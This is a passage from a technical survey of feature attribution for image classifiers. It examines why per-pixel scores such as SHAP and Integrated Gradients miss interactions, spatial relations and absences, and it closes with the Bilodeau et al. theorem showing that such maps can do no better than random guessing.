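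Tomaszewska and Biecek accept that existing methods could show whether a network that looks for tumours also uses the tissue around the spot it has to judge, because that question is about place. They criticise how these methods handle relations between regions.

Tomaszewska and Biecek illustrated this by fine-tuning two networks, a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer, on two tasks. On KITTI, which contains pictures taken from a car, the networks had to estimate which distance band the nearest vehicle was in. On dSprites, which contains simple shapes, they had to estimate a shape's orientation. Tomaszewska and Biecek then applied five methods to pictures that the networks had judged correctly: plain gradients, Integrated Gradients, occlusion, LIME and GradientSHAP, a relative of SHAP that uses gradients. They found the maps inaccurate, vague and hard to interpret. In a picture where the nearest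 vehicle was 8 to 20 metres away, LIME highlighted that vehicle, but a network that tells cars from planes might have produced the same map.

These trials are unscored illustrations. Tomaszewska and Biecek show a handful of example pictures and base their verdict on their own reading of them. They also did not establish what the networks relied on. A network can use a car's apparent size or its height in the frame to estimate its distance, without relating the car to any other object, and each dSprites picture contains only one shape. So neither task tests the two-triangles case, where the label depends on the relation between separate objects. The LIME example is the most useful because its map highlighted the right object but did not show what the network had to work out about it.

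An obvious reply is that the viewer has the photograph too. Anyone can see how the triangles lie, so the map only needs to say which objects counted. This works if the network used the arrangement, but the viewer has no way of knowing whether it did. Take a row of three on/off pixels and two classifiers. The "neighbours" classifier outputs 1 if two adjacent pixels are on, and the "any two" classifier outputs 1 if any two are on:

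$$f_{\text{neighbours}}=x_1x_2+x_2x_3-x_1x_2x_3,\qquad f_{\text{any two}}=x_1x_2+x_1x_3+x_2x_3-2x_1x_2x_3.$$

In the input, the first two pixels are on and the third is off, and in the baseline all three are off. The third pixel already has its baseline value, so SHAP and Integrated Gradients give it 0. With $x_3=0$, both formulas reduce to $x_1x_2$, and the first two pixels score ½ each, as in AND. Occlusion and the gradient give (1, 1, 0) for both classifiers. For either classifier, a viewer sees two highlighted dots side by side. Moving the second dot to the far end of the row changes the neighbours classifier's output to 0 but leaves the other's at 1.

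Something similar may happen with a well-known drawing of a face that has the eyes, nose and mouth in the wrong places. Tomaszewska and Biecek expect an ordinary convolutional network to accept it as a face, and a capsule network, which is designed to keep track of how parts fit together, to reject it. They also expect the maps for both networks to highlight the same features, but they did not run the comparison.

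### How large does the error have to be?

You, Qu and colleagues (2023), in *Sum-of-Parts*, tried to measure how badly one score per feature must misdescribe a joint effect. They start with $d$ on/off features, all on, and a classifier that multiplies them, which is AND with more inputs. For each of the $2^d$ subsets of features, they compare the fall in output when those features are switched off with the sum of their scores. Then they add up the errors:

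$$\text{total deletion error}=\sum_{S}\Big|f(x)-f(x\text{ without }S)-\sum_{i\in S}\phi_i\Big|.$$

For this classifier, no choice of scores brings the total to zero. You et al. computed the smallest possible total for 2 to 20 features and fitted a curve that grows by a factor of about 1.94 with each added feature. They conjecture that the exponential growth continues, but prove only that a linear program gives a lower bound at each size.

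For the product, the conjecture can be confirmed by hand. The features are interchangeable and the total is a convex function of the scores, so equal scores do at least as well as any others. If each score is $a$, the total is

$$\sum_{k=1}^{d}\binom{d}{k}\,|1-ka|.$$

For even $d$, this is smallest at $a=2/d$, where it equals $\binom{d}{d/2}-1$. This minimum grows exponentially with $d$, from 1 for two features to 5 for four and 184,755 for twenty.

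But the result sounds worse than it is, because the number of subsets doubles with each feature, so the total error will grow quickly even if the error on each subset is modest. Twenty features have 1,048,576 subsets, but the smallest possible average error is about 0.18, down from 0.31 for four features. Common methods don't use the best possible scores, though. SHAP and Integrated Gradients both give each feature $1/d$, and their average error stays close to ½ as $d$ grows. With twenty features, switching off any one of them lowers the output by 1, but its score is 0.05.

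The result also depends on the direction of the test. If the test starts from a blank image and adds features, the total error for a product need never exceed 1, because scores of zero are right for every subset except the full one. To get an error that grows in this direction, You and colleagues divide the features into three equal groups and add two products that both include the middle group. The smallest total error then appears to grow by about 22% with each feature, again based on a curve fitted up to twenty features, while the number of subsets doubles. They also note that ReLU networks, the usual kind in image classification, can represent such functions, so the problem can arise in a network. This does not show how often trained classifiers compute anything like a product of twenty features.

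You and colleagues attribute the difficulty to "highly correlated features", but this term is confusing. As Butler, Feng and Djurić (2025) point out in *Higher-Order Feature Attribution*, an interaction is a property of the model's behaviour and does not depend on whether the inputs correlate in the data. Even if the pixels in the AND example were statistically independent, the scores would be just as uninformative. Butler and colleagues also state the conclusion of the two-pixel examples in general terms: attributions to single features are not enough to detect an interaction.

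### Scores for pairs and sets

Giving scores to groups removes the error in the cases You and colleagues study. If a product of features gets a single score of 1, which is removed when any of those features is turned off, the scores correctly predict the change in output for every deletion. You and colleagues prove that a polynomial needs at most one score for each distinct group of features that it multiplies together. The OR of two pixels needs three scores, 1 for each pixel and −1 for the pair. When both pixels are on, turning pixel 1 off removes its own score and the pair's score. These add up to $1-1=0$, which matches the output because it does not change.

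Those three numbers are an instance of the Möbius transform, which separates what a set of features does jointly from what its smaller subsets already do. For two pixels with an all-off baseline,

$$m_1=f(1,0)-f(0,0),\qquad m_{12}=f(1,1)-f(1,0)-f(0,1)+f(0,0).$$

For the pair, this gives $1-0-0+0=1$ for AND, $1-1-1+0=-1$ for OR, $1-\tfrac12-\tfrac12+0=0$ for the mean and $1-0-0+1=2$ for sameness. A positive score means that the pixels contribute more together than separately, and a negative score means that their contributions overlap.

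With more than two features, there are too many subsets to report, so researchers use indices that stop at pairs. Baniecki, Biecek and Fumagalli (2026), in *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions*, compare several. The Shapley-Taylor index averages the pair's joint effect over different sets $S$ of other features that might be present:

$$\psi_{ij}=\sum_{S\not\ni i,j}\frac{2}{d\binom{d-1}{|S|}}\Big[f(S\cup\{i,j\})-f(S\cup\{i\})-f(S\cup\{j\})+f(S)\Big].$$

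Here $f(S)$ is the output with only the features in $S$ present. With just two pixels, there are no others to average over, so the index equals $m_{12}$. Baniecki and colleagues show that SHAP's score for a feature is its separate effect plus half of each pair score that includes it. For AND that is $0+\tfrac12$, for OR $1-\tfrac12$, and for the mean $\tfrac12+0$. The three maps coincide because SHAP adds half of the pair's score to each pixel's score.

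Integrated Hessians, which Janizek and colleagues introduced, reaches pairs by applying Integrated Gradients twice. The first pass gives pixel 1 a score, and the second divides that score among the pixels. Butler and colleagues generalise the procedure to three or more passes and write the score for two different features as

$$a_{ij}=(x_i-x'_i)(x_j-x'_j)\int_0^1\!\!\int_0^1\frac{\partial^2 f}{\partial x_i\,\partial x_j}\,st\;ds\,dt.$$

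The second derivative measures how the slope for one pixel changes with the other pixel. It is constant in each case, at 1 for AND, −1 for OR, 0 for the mean and 2 for sameness. Multiplying these constants by $\int\!\!\int st\,ds\,dt=\tfrac14$ gives pair scores of ¼, −¼, 0 and ½. The rest of each pixel's score goes to the pixel paired with itself, which is $\int\!\!\int st\,ds\,dt=\tfrac14$ for AND and $\int\!\!\int(1-st)\,ds\,dt=\tfrac34$ for OR.

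| Classifier | Shapley-Taylor: each pixel alone | Shapley-Taylor: the pair | Integrated Hessians: each pixel with itself | Integrated Hessians: each pixel with the other |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AND | 0 | 1 | ¼ | ¼ |
| OR | 1 | −1 | ¾ | −¼ |
| Mean | ½ | 0 | ½ | 0 |
| Sameness | −1 | 2 | −½ | ½ |

Both methods now distinguish all four classifiers. They disagree about AND, where neither pixel has an effect alone but Integrated Hessians still gives each one ¼. Baniecki and colleagues call this leakage and give another example where part of a joint effect ends up in the separate scores.

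Their own proposal, meta-attribution, measures how much the presence of one feature changes another feature's score. In AND, pixel 1 has a SHAP score of 0 when pixel 2 is off and ½ when it is on, so pixel 2's effect on pixel 1's score is +½. In OR, pixel 1 scores 1 when pixel 2 is off and ½ when it is on, so the effect is −½. The effect is 0 for the mean and +1 for sameness. Adding the effects in both directions gives the Shapley-Taylor score. The approach works with any attribution method that can run on a partly masked input. With gradient-based methods, the effects in the two directions can differ. For the term $x_1x_2^2$, the version built on Integrated Gradients gives one third of the joint effect to $x_1$'s score and two thirds to $x_2$'s.

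Baniecki and colleagues tested meta-attributions on networks that match text with images. They placed pictures of four objects in a grid and measured how much of an explanation's interaction score linked each object's name to the right picture. Random scores get 0.25. With all four names in the text, three ordinary attribution methods got 0.25 on a CLIP model, and their meta-attribution versions got between 0.84 and 0.90. The improvement is real, but the ordinary methods' 0.25 is weak evidence of the quality of their maps, because a patch's single score cannot be tied to one word more than another. The test also measures only whether words are linked to the right places, not whether the explanation captures how the pictures are positioned relative to each other.

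The amount of computation and reading required seriously limits all of these methods. Baniecki and colleagues compute their scores exactly for fewer than 20 features and recommend sampling beyond that. Dividing a 224-by-224 image into patches of 16 by 16 pixels gives 196 regions and 19,110 pairs, which is too many for a person to read, though a computer can process them. Baniecki and colleagues acknowledge that scores for joint effects increase the user's mental effort as well as the computation. Patches also blur any relation between details smaller than a patch.

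*H-Sets* (Mehrotra, Clifford and colleagues, 2026) searches for a few large sets of pixels to keep the detail. The method first divides the picture into segments with a separate segmentation model. Within a segment, it starts at the pixel with the highest Integrated Gradients score, adds pixels whose second derivative with that pixel exceeds a threshold, and then continues from the added pixels. A set can have up to 2,000 features on ImageNet, and the method builds five sets per picture. It scores each set by the size of the output's slope as the set's pixels move together from the baseline to the input, adding up the results for sampled subsets.

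In the two-pixel example, the second derivative is 1 for AND, which passes the threshold of 0.5 set by Mehrotra and colleagues. For OR it is −1, so their procedure as defined would not pair the pixels, even though the pixels interact just as strongly. The set scores are also never negative, so they cannot show that two regions duplicate each other. Mehrotra and colleagues then merge the sets into one heatmap, which again has one number per pixel. A reader who sees only the heatmap, and not the sets, cannot tell which regions belonged together.

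Mehrotra and colleagues report that the maps from *H-Sets* are more faithful than those of five other methods, judged by how far accuracy falls when they replace the highest-scoring pixels. On ImageNet pictures with the VGG network, *H-Sets* scored 0.34 on this measure and Integrated Gradients 0.13. The measure tests whether the marked pixels matter, not whether they interact. Part of the advantage comes from the choice of starting pixels. When Mehrotra and colleagues chose these at random within the segments, the method did worse than Integrated Gradients in four of the eight combinations of network and dataset. With VGG, *H-Sets* took 23.6 seconds to produce an explanation per ImageNet picture, against 0.13 seconds for Integrated Gradients. With MobileNet, a much smaller network, it took 46.5 seconds.

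Weiqiu You and colleagues change the classifier instead. Their system picks groups of regions, has a pretrained network make a prediction from each group separately, and takes a weighted sum of the predictions. Each group's contribution to the answer is therefore exact by construction. However, this explains the new system and not the network someone may already be using, and each group's prediction still comes from a network whose internal workings nobody can interpret. If a group contains a person and a stethoscope, its score does not show whether the prediction depended on the person wearing the stethoscope.

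### Why a pair's score does not name the relation

Scores for single pixels and pairs can still fail to show that a relation among three pixels mattered. For example, one classifier might need all three pixels, $x_1x_2x_3$, while another averages the three possible pairs, $(x_1x_2+x_1x_3+x_2x_3)/3$. With all three pixels on and an all-off baseline, the Shapley-Taylor index gives every pair ⅓ and every single pixel 0 for both classifiers. Switching off one pixel lowers the first classifier's output from 1 to 0 and the second's from 1 to ⅓. Scores for triples would distinguish the two classifiers, but a 224-by-224 image has about 21 trillion triples.

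Even a score for every subset of pixels cannot show whether a spatial relation mattered. In the row of three pixels, the neighbours classifier and the "any two" classifier have identical outputs whenever the third pixel is off. It is off in every subset of the input, so the Möbius transform gives both classifiers a score of 1 for the first two pixels as a pair and 0 for everything else. Shapley-Taylor, Integrated Hessians and meta-attributions built on SHAP or Integrated Gradients also give the two classifiers identical scores. The pair's score correctly shows that the output depended on the two dots together. Testing whether they had to be adjacent requires an image with a dot somewhere else, which deleting dots never produces.

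Haldekar and colleagues made heatmaps for networks trained to recognise relations such as "above" and "behind", but Tomaszewska and Biecek note that without the captions it would be difficult to tell which relation a heatmap showed. Rabold and colleagues combined LIME with a system that learns logical rules, so that the explanation can also state how the parts are arranged. Both Haldekar's and Rabold's groups used simple objects on plain backgrounds and chose in advance which relations there were to find.

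## Can the scores show that the absence of something mattered?

A classifier can also rely on what a picture lacks. Dhurandhar, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Explanations based on the Missing*, compare this with medical diagnosis. If a patient has a cough, a cold and a fever but no sputum or chills, a doctor will probably diagnose flu rather than pneumonia. Their picture example is a handwritten 3, which would become a 5 with a short horizontal line at the top. They argue that an explanation of the answer "3" should mention the missing line as well as the strokes that are there.

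The missing line has a place on a map, the black background where it would go, but many absences have no such place. In an example from *What is Missing?* (Hesse and colleagues, 2026), a network classifies a dog as an Irish Setter partly because it detects no features typical of other breeds. The absence of another breed's snout doesn't belong to any particular pixel in the photograph.

Dhurandhar and colleagues search for the smallest addition to the image that would change the class. To do this, they have to define "nothing there". They use the background value, which is black for the digits and could be the most common pixel value for a colour photograph. This works for white strokes on black, but no single value means "empty" in a photograph. They also distinguish a missing feature from a negative score, which marks something in the picture that counts against the class. The line's absence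 counts in favour of "3".

### One pixel and two baselines

Suppose a classifier looks at the green value $G$ of one pixel and reports whether green is missing:

$$f=1-G.$$

On a black pixel, $G=0$ and the output is 1. With only one feature, completeness fixes the score, so Integrated Gradients and SHAP agree. If the baseline's green value is $G'$, the score is

$$\phi=(1-0)-(1-G')=G'.$$

The pixel gets a score of 0 with a black baseline and 1 with a green baseline. The 0 is correct because the classifier outputs 1 on both the pixel and the black baseline, so there is no difference to attribute. But a classifier that always outputs 1 would also give the pixel a score of 0. An absence gets a score only if the baseline contains the missing thing at that location.

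Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline on which the output is near zero, and say a black image signifies the absence of objects. These conflict for a detector of absence, because its output is highest on the black image. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) gives a medical example of the problem. With an all-zero baseline, a patient's blood sugar level of zero would get a score of zero, although that level would be fatal.

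A baseline that contains the missing thing everywhere doesn't help much either when the picture has many pixels. For example, suppose a classifier of 32-by-32-pixel pictures outputs 1 only if no pixel is green, $f=\prod_i(1-G_i)$. On a picture without green, an all-green baseline gives each of the 1,024 pixels a score of 1/1,024, which looks like a faint, even tint. A baseline with a single green pixel gives that pixel a score of 1 and every other pixel a score of 0, although green would have mattered just as much anywhere else.

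Another option is to average over many baselines drawn from a dataset. *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors* (2019) recommends this because it avoids forcing any one pixel value to be unimportant. If half of the dataset's pictures have one green pixel at a random location, each pixel of a picture without green scores 1/2,048. The scores correctly add up to ½, but a reader still couldn't tell from the map that a green pixel is missing.

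*On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (2025) proposes a stricter rule for medical images. The baseline should be a plausible image close to the original, with no remaining evidence for the class. For a scan that a network calls "healthy", such a baseline would be the same scan with a disease added. The map could then mark where the lesion would have been, but someone still has to choose the disease and where to put it.

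The plain gradient doesn't need a baseline. For $f=1-G$ it is −1, which correctly shows that adding green would lower the output. A map that drops the sign loses this information. The gradient can still miss an absence where the output is flat, for example if adding a little green doesn't change the classifier's output.

Absence also complicates tests that check attribution maps against planted signals. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (Zhou, Booth and colleagues, 2021) describes a dataset with a watermark on the top edge of one class and on the bottom edge of the other. A network could recognise the second class by its empty top edge, so a map that marked this edge would be right. Zhou and colleagues point out that some earlier tests would have counted the map as wrong, because they accepted scores only where the picture's own signal was. Their own test accepts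 scores anywhere the signal could have been in either class.

In their own experiment, they assigned labels at random and changed only the pictures of one class, for example by adding a watermark or blurring an area. 70 of 100 networks reached above 95% test accuracy, which they could do only by using the change. Nearly all of the score should therefore have fallen in the area where the change could occur, but none of the five methods tested did this consistently. SHAP did best, placing on average 69% of its score in an area covering 40% of the picture. These figures don't isolate the effect of absence, because some of the changes, such as blur, are hard to mark even when they are present.

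### How a network can respond to something missing

Hesse and colleagues say that a unit encodes the absence of a concept if adding the concept to an input lowers the unit's activation $a$:

$$a(x\text{ with the concept})<a(x\text{ without it}).$$

Most image classifiers use ReLU, a step that replaces negative values with zero, so a unit that only received negative signals would output zero whether or not the concept was there. It also needs a positive source. In the simplest construction,

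$$a=\max(0,\;p-wc),$$

where $c$ is the output of a unit that detects the concept, $w$ is a positive number and $p$ is the positive source. This source can be another feature in the picture, an average over the previous layer or a constant.

The positive source explains why a map can look complete when it isn't. Let $p$ be the brightness $P$ of a red pixel, let $c$ be the green value $G$ of another pixel, and set $w=1$. The input has red but no green, so $P=1$, $G=0$ and the output is 1. Integrated Gradients and SHAP give the same scores for each of three baselines:

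| Baseline | Output on the baseline | Red pixel's score | Green pixel's score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neither colour | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Both colours | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Green only | 0 | ½ | ½ |

All three baselines pass the check for a near-zero output, and in each case the scores add up to the full output. With the first baseline, the usual black image, the red pixel gets the entire score, so a user would have no reason to suspect that the missing green mattered.

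Hesse and colleagues show the same problem with the Hassenstein-Reichardt detector, a model of how insects see motion. Their small, hand-built network takes two consecutive video frames, and its first layer detects motion to the right and to the left. One output subtracts leftward motion from rightward motion, so it responds to rightward motion only when leftward motion is absent. The other output averages the two. Integrated Gradients correctly marks motion in both directions for the averaging output, but marks only the rightward motion for the subtracting output.

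Hesse and colleagues also trained a two-layer network to decide whether a 32-by-32-pixel picture contains a green pixel. Every picture has 8 to 12 pixels of other colours, and half also have a green one. The other pixels carry no information about whether green is present, but the network relied on them to make its "no green" output positive, and gave green a negative weight. On pictures without green, Integrated Gradients highlighted only the other pixels. When the researchers added a green pixel to these pictures, the average "no green" output fell from 0.22 to −0.11.

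A method that compares two pictures came closer to showing whether an absence mattered, but still could not settle it. Goyal, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Counterfactual Visual Explanations*, take a picture and a second one from another class, then look for the fewest regions to swap in from the second so that the network changes its answer. On the green-pixel network, this method correctly picked out the green pixel. But the network answers with whichever of its two outputs is higher, and a swap can reverse their order by lowering the "green" output, raising the "no green" output or both. The explanation therefore does not show whether the network relied on the presence of green, its absence or both. This matters to someone trying to repair the network, but hardly to someone who only wants to know what would change the answer.

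### Inserting patches into ImageNet pictures

These networks are tiny, so Hesse and colleagues also tested three standard networks trained on ImageNet. For each unit in the last layer before the classifier, they took the 100 pictures that activated it most and pasted a patch of 48 by 48 pixels into a random corner. The patch was either random, one of those that activated the unit least, or one of those that activated it most. The random patches control for the damage that any pasted square does to a picture. The table gives the mean activation over all pictures and units:

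| Network | No patch | Random patch | Least activating patch | Most activating patch |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VGG19 | 2.98 | 2.68 | 0.94 | 3.88 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| ViT-B/16 | −0.14 | −0.18 | −0.24 | −0.17 |

In VGG19 and ResNet-50, a random patch made little difference to the activation, while the least activating patches removed most of it. An earlier method describes what a unit detects in logical terms such as "not water". Patches chosen by that method lowered the activation no more than random ones did.

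The result is weaker for ViT-B/16, a vision transformer. The least activating patches lowered the mean by 0.10, compared with 0.04 for random patches. Hesse and colleagues also measured this network differently, using the lowest activation at any position in the picture, because the part of a transformer that normally summarises the whole picture barely reacted to the patches.

They report that the effect was statistically significant for all 512 units in VGG19, 2,036 of 2,048 in ResNet-50 and 615 of 768 in ViT-B/16. These counts are less impressive than they look because the search picks the patches that activate a unit least. It will nearly always find something that lowers the activation, which is all their definition of an encoded absence requires. The size of the drop is better evidence than the counts, and the effect on the network's answers is better evidence than either.

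To measure that effect, Hesse and colleagues took pictures that ResNet-50 had classified correctly and pasted eight patches along the borders of each, chosen from those that least activate the picture's most important unit. ResNet-50's answer changed in 84% of cases, compared with 8% for random patches. But a patch showing part of another dog can also change the answer by adding evidence for that dog's breed. When they ruled this out by preventing any unit's activation from rising, the answer changed in 8.2% of cases, compared with 3.5% for random patches. So suppression alone does affect ResNet-50's answers, but only in about one picture in twenty beyond what random patches do. They consider this estimate conservative because they chose the patches for only one unit.

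Hesse and colleagues also looked at what the patches contained. The least activating patches for a unit important to one class often came from similar classes, such as Leonbergers for a unit important to Border Collies. This makes sense for telling similar breeds apart, but the evidence is illustrative, because they selected three patches by hand from the eight least activating for each unit. For two units whose full sets they show, the eight patches contain several different concepts.

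### A skin-lesion network that relied on a missing patch

Overlooking an absence can undermine an attempt to repair a network. In a public collection of skin-lesion photographs, coloured patches often appear next to benign lesions. Hesse and colleagues exaggerated this pattern by adding artificial patches to all benign training pictures and to no malignant ones. A network can then treat a patch as evidence for "benign" or the lack of one as evidence for "malignant".

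A common repair adds a penalty during training for any score that falls on the patch. Usually the penalty applies only to the map for the picture's correct class, in this case "benign", so Hesse and colleagues call it presence debiasing. Their own version also penalises the patch's score in the map for "malignant", computed on the same benign pictures. They tested each network on pictures without patches and on pictures with the bias inverted, where only the malignant lesions had patches. The figures are average accuracies over five training runs:

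| Training | Benign, no patch | Malignant, no patch | Malignant, patch | Average without patches | Average with inverted bias |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No debiasing | 0.04 | 0.99 | 0.00 | 0.51 | 0.02 |
| Debiasing on presence | 0.66 | 0.88 | 0.17 | 0.77 | 0.41 |
| Debiasing on presence and absence | 0.74 | 0.88 | 0.43 | 0.81 | 0.59 |

After presence debiasing, a patch on a malignant lesion still made the network call it benign most of the time in the inverted test. Accuracy on pictures without patches didn't reveal this problem, since the network reached 0.81, the same as a network trained on unbiased pictures. The usual maps also gave little sign of it. On benign pictures with patches, the patch received 8% of the score after presence debiasing and 7% after the fuller version, down from 40% with no debiasing.

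The fuller version reached 0.59 on the inverted test, well short of the 0.81 it reached without patches. All of the shortfall comes from malignant pictures, where adding a patch cut accuracy from 0.88 to 0.43. This drop is hard to reconcile with Hesse and colleagues' claim that their strategy successfully removed the bias. The network may still have relied on the patches, because the penalty shrinks the scores without making them zero, and a small score does not guarantee a small effect. They also chose the strength of the penalty for accuracy on unbiased pictures, which may not be the best strength for the inverted test. Or the patches may have disrupted the pictures in some other way. Hesse and colleagues could have checked this by testing the network trained without bias on pictures with patches added, but they report no such test.

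The benefit also varied with the set-up. Penalising absence as well raised accuracy on the inverted test from 0.46 to 0.64 when only half of the training pictures had the bias. With a vision transformer, accuracy rose only from 0.56 to 0.60.

### Maps computed on images of other classes

The second penalty in that experiment uses the first part of Hesse and colleagues' proposed remedy, computing the map for a class on pictures of other classes. For the one-pixel classifier $f=1-G$, this means scoring the "no green" output on a green pixel. With a black baseline, the score is $(1-0)\times(-1)=-1$. This reverses the earlier comparison with a green baseline, because the green is now in the picture and absent from the baseline. In the motion detector, the same procedure gives leftward motion a negative score for the rightward output, and in the green-pixel network it gives the green pixel a negative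 score for "no green". The maps need to keep their signs, since a map of magnitudes would make the green pixel look like support for "no green".

The second part is to search for inputs that minimise a unit's activation, whereas researchers usually look for those that maximise it. For the motion detector's rightward output, the minimising input is leftward motion. Searching for such inputs can suggest which absences matter before anyone computes a map.

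Hamblin, Saha and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Inhibition through Maximally Tense Images*, had already questioned such searches. ReLU discards negative values, so an input that drives a unit far below zero may have no more effect on the rest of the network than one that leaves it at zero. In their experiment, people shown the pictures that activated a unit most could learn to predict which ones activated it least if the unit was in the first layer, but not if it was in a later layer. Hamblin and colleagues prefer to study pictures that excite and inhibit a unit at the same time. The patch test partly meets their objection because it adds the inhibiting patch to pictures that strongly activate the unit. In VGG19 and ResNet-50, the mean stayed above zero.

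They also showed that negative scores don't necessarily mean that the absence of something mattered. They trained small networks to compute the absolute values of six unrelated numbers. With 12 hidden units, each input number affected only its own output. With fewer units, the numbers had to share them, and positive and negative scores appeared between unrelated numbers because the network was cancelling interference. In the skin-lesion network, too, malignant pictures without a patch already had large negative scores, totalling 927 on average. The total rose to 1,469 when Hesse and colleagues added a patch. A negative score alone therefore doesn't show that an absence mattered, but it is a reason to add or remove the feature and measure the output.

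Another problem is the amount of computation. The extra maps roughly doubled it in the skin-lesion experiment, which had two classes. With ImageNet's 1,000 classes, a full set would require 1,000 maps per picture. Hesse and colleagues suggest computing maps only for the pictures that supplied a unit's least activating patches. In a trial with 10 such pictures per unit, the average negative score was 178, compared with 112 for random pictures, so the shortcut finds stronger inhibition, although random pictures also show a lot of it.

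The remedy still produces attribution maps with one score per pixel. With a black baseline, a black pixel gets a score of 0 for both a detector of missing green and a classifier that always outputs 1. A green pixel gets −1 for the detector but still gets 0 for the constant classifier. The limit therefore applies to a single image's map, not to every set of maps. A second map helps only if its image contains the missing thing, so someone must either suspect what is missing or have a dataset that happens to include it.

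## What does the random-guessing theorem prove?

The earlier examples showed small groups of classifiers that shared a map, each under one method and one baseline. Bilodeau and colleagues proved a more general result in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2024. It covers every attribution method that is complete and linear, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients, and every possible rule for reading the scores. Unless the user knows that the model is of some simple kind, no rule can guarantee better answers than random guessing about how the output responds to small changes in a pixel.

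The proof is short and needs only simple models in which the pixels do not interact, so this difficulty is separate from the one with AND and OR. A complete method compares the model's output on the image with its output on a baseline, which is usually far from the image, but the user wants to know what happens close to the image.

### From a question to a test

Take an image $x$, one of its pixels $j$ and a radius $\delta$. Write $x_{j\to t}$ for the image in which pixel $j$ has the value $t$ and all other pixels stay as they are. The counterfactual model behaviour near $x$ is the curve

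$$t\mapsto f(x_{j\to t}),\qquad |t-x_j|\le\delta.$$

A user rarely needs the whole curve. Someone who wants to raise the output needs to know whether it rises or falls as the pixel's value increases, and someone worried about a watermark needs to know whether the output changes with the pixel at all. Bilodeau and colleagues treat the user's question as a choice between two hypotheses about the model. The null hypothesis is that the model belongs to a set $F_0$, for example the models whose output rises with the pixel throughout the window from $x_j-\delta$ to $x_j+\delta$. The alternative is that it belongs to another set $F_1$, for example those whose output falls throughout the window. The test need not classify models in neither set, such as those whose output rises and then falls within the window.

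The user knows the image, the baseline and the attribution method, but sees only the scores, not the model. A test is a function $h$ that takes all $p$ scores and returns the probability of rejecting the null hypothesis. It can be a threshold, a neural network trained on attribution maps, or a person looking at a heatmap. Merging colour channels, smoothing the map or dropping the signs can't help, because the result still depends only on the scores.

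Two numbers describe how well a test does:

$$\text{Spec}(h)=\inf_{f\in F_0}\big[1-h(\Phi(f,\mu,x))\big],\qquad \text{Sens}(h)=\inf_{f\in F_1}h(\Phi(f,\mu,x)).$$

Specificity is the probability that the test keeps the null hypothesis when it is true, and sensitivity is the probability that the test rejects it when it is false. The symbol "inf" means the lowest value over all models in the set, so both are worst cases. Statisticians call the rejection of a true null hypothesis a type I error and the acceptance of a false one a type II error. High specificity therefore means few type I errors, and high sensitivity means few type II errors. (The paper swaps these two names in its explanation, which does not affect the mathematics.)

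A perfect test has a specificity and a sensitivity of 1. A coin that rejects the null hypothesis with probability $q$, whatever the scores, has a specificity of $1-q$ and a sensitivity of $q$. Always giving the same answer is the special case in which $q$ is 0 or 1. The theorem states that every test satisfies

$$\text{Spec}(h)\le 1-\text{Sens}(h).$$

The coin achieves equality without looking at the map, so no way of reading the map can beat it on both counts.

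### One pixel, two opposite models

Suppose that a model looks at a single pixel with values from −1 to 1, that the baseline is 0, and that the pixel's value in the image is 0.8. With a radius of 0.1, the question is what happens between 0.7 and 0.9. Consider two models:

$$f_{\text{up}}(t)=t,\qquad f_{\text{down}}(t)=\begin{cases}\tfrac97 t & \text{if } t\le 0.7,\\[2pt] 1.6-t & \text{if } t>0.7.\end{cases}$$

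The second model's output rises from 0 at the baseline to 0.9 at $t=0.7$ and then falls. Both models output 0.8 on the image and 0 on the baseline, so completeness requires the same score for both, $0.8-0=0.8$. But raising the pixel to 0.9 raises the first model's output to 0.9 and lowers the second's to 0.7. Telling the user the outputs on the image and the baseline would not help, since they are the same for both models.

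Integrated Gradients, for example, multiplies the distance from the baseline, 0.8, by the average slope along the path to the image. For the second model, the slope is 9/7 over the first seven-eighths of the path and −1 over the last eighth, which averages to $\tfrac98-\tfrac18=1$. The average includes the negative slope near the image, but the positive slope over the rest of the path outweighs it.

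The score can also change while the behaviour near the image stays the same. If the first model instead starts at 0.8 on the baseline, declines slowly to 0.7 at $t=0.7$ and follows $t$ from there, its score is $0.8-0.8=0$, although it responds to small changes exactly as before. The second model can also score 0 if it starts at 0.8, climbs slowly to 0.9 at $t=0.7$ and then follows $1.6-t$. A third model that outputs a constant 0.8 throughout the window can also have either score.

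| Behaviour between 0.7 and 0.9 | Score if the baseline output is 0 | Score if the baseline output is 0.8 | Gradient at 0.8 | Effect of raising the pixel to 0.9 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rises, $t$ | 0.8 | 0 | 1 | +0.1 |
| Falls, $1.6-t$ | 0.8 | 0 | −1 | −0.1 |
| Flat, 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Any other score $s$ is also possible if the baseline output is $0.8-s$. For instance, a baseline output of 1.3 gives the rising model a score of −0.5.

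Suppose a test rejects "the output rises" with probability $q$ when the score is 0.8. It wrongly rejects the rising model with probability $q$, so its specificity is at most $1-q$. It also correctly rejects the falling model with probability $q$, so its sensitivity is at most $q$. Its sensitivity and specificity therefore add up to at most 1, consistent with the theorem.

In the worst case, the most natural rule does worse than a fair coin. The rule is to conclude that the output rises with the pixel whenever the score is positive. It is wrong about the falling model with a score of 0.8, so its sensitivity is 0, and wrong about the rising model with a score of −0.5, so its specificity is also 0. A fair coin has ½ for each. The rule may still do well on the models that people actually train.

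### The two assumptions

The general result allows the baseline to be a distribution $\mu$ and the model to use any number of pixels. It assumes that the baseline puts some weight outside the window:

$$P_{X\sim\mu}\big(|X_j-x_j|>\delta\big)>0.$$

A black image meets this condition at every pixel that differs from black by more than $\delta$, and the whole training set usually meets it too.

The condition matters because a baseline inside the window can reveal local behaviour. If the baseline in the example were 0.75, the rising model would score $0.8-0.75=0.05$ and the falling model $0.8-0.85=-0.05$, so the signs would give the right directions. The score would then measure the effect of a small change. But a baseline inside the window does not always help. For example, black pixels score zero against a black baseline.

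Adding more baselines doesn't help if they all lie outside the window. In a one-pixel model, each baseline shows only how the output on the image compares with the output at another point outside the window.

The other assumption concerns the model class $F$, the set of models that the user cannot rule out in advance. It has to contain enough piecewise linear functions, which consist of straight segments joined end to end. For the proof below it is sufficient that

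$$F\supseteq\Big\{\textstyle\sum_{j}f_j(x_j)\;:\;\text{each } f_j \text{ is continuous and piecewise linear with a few segments}\Big\}.$$

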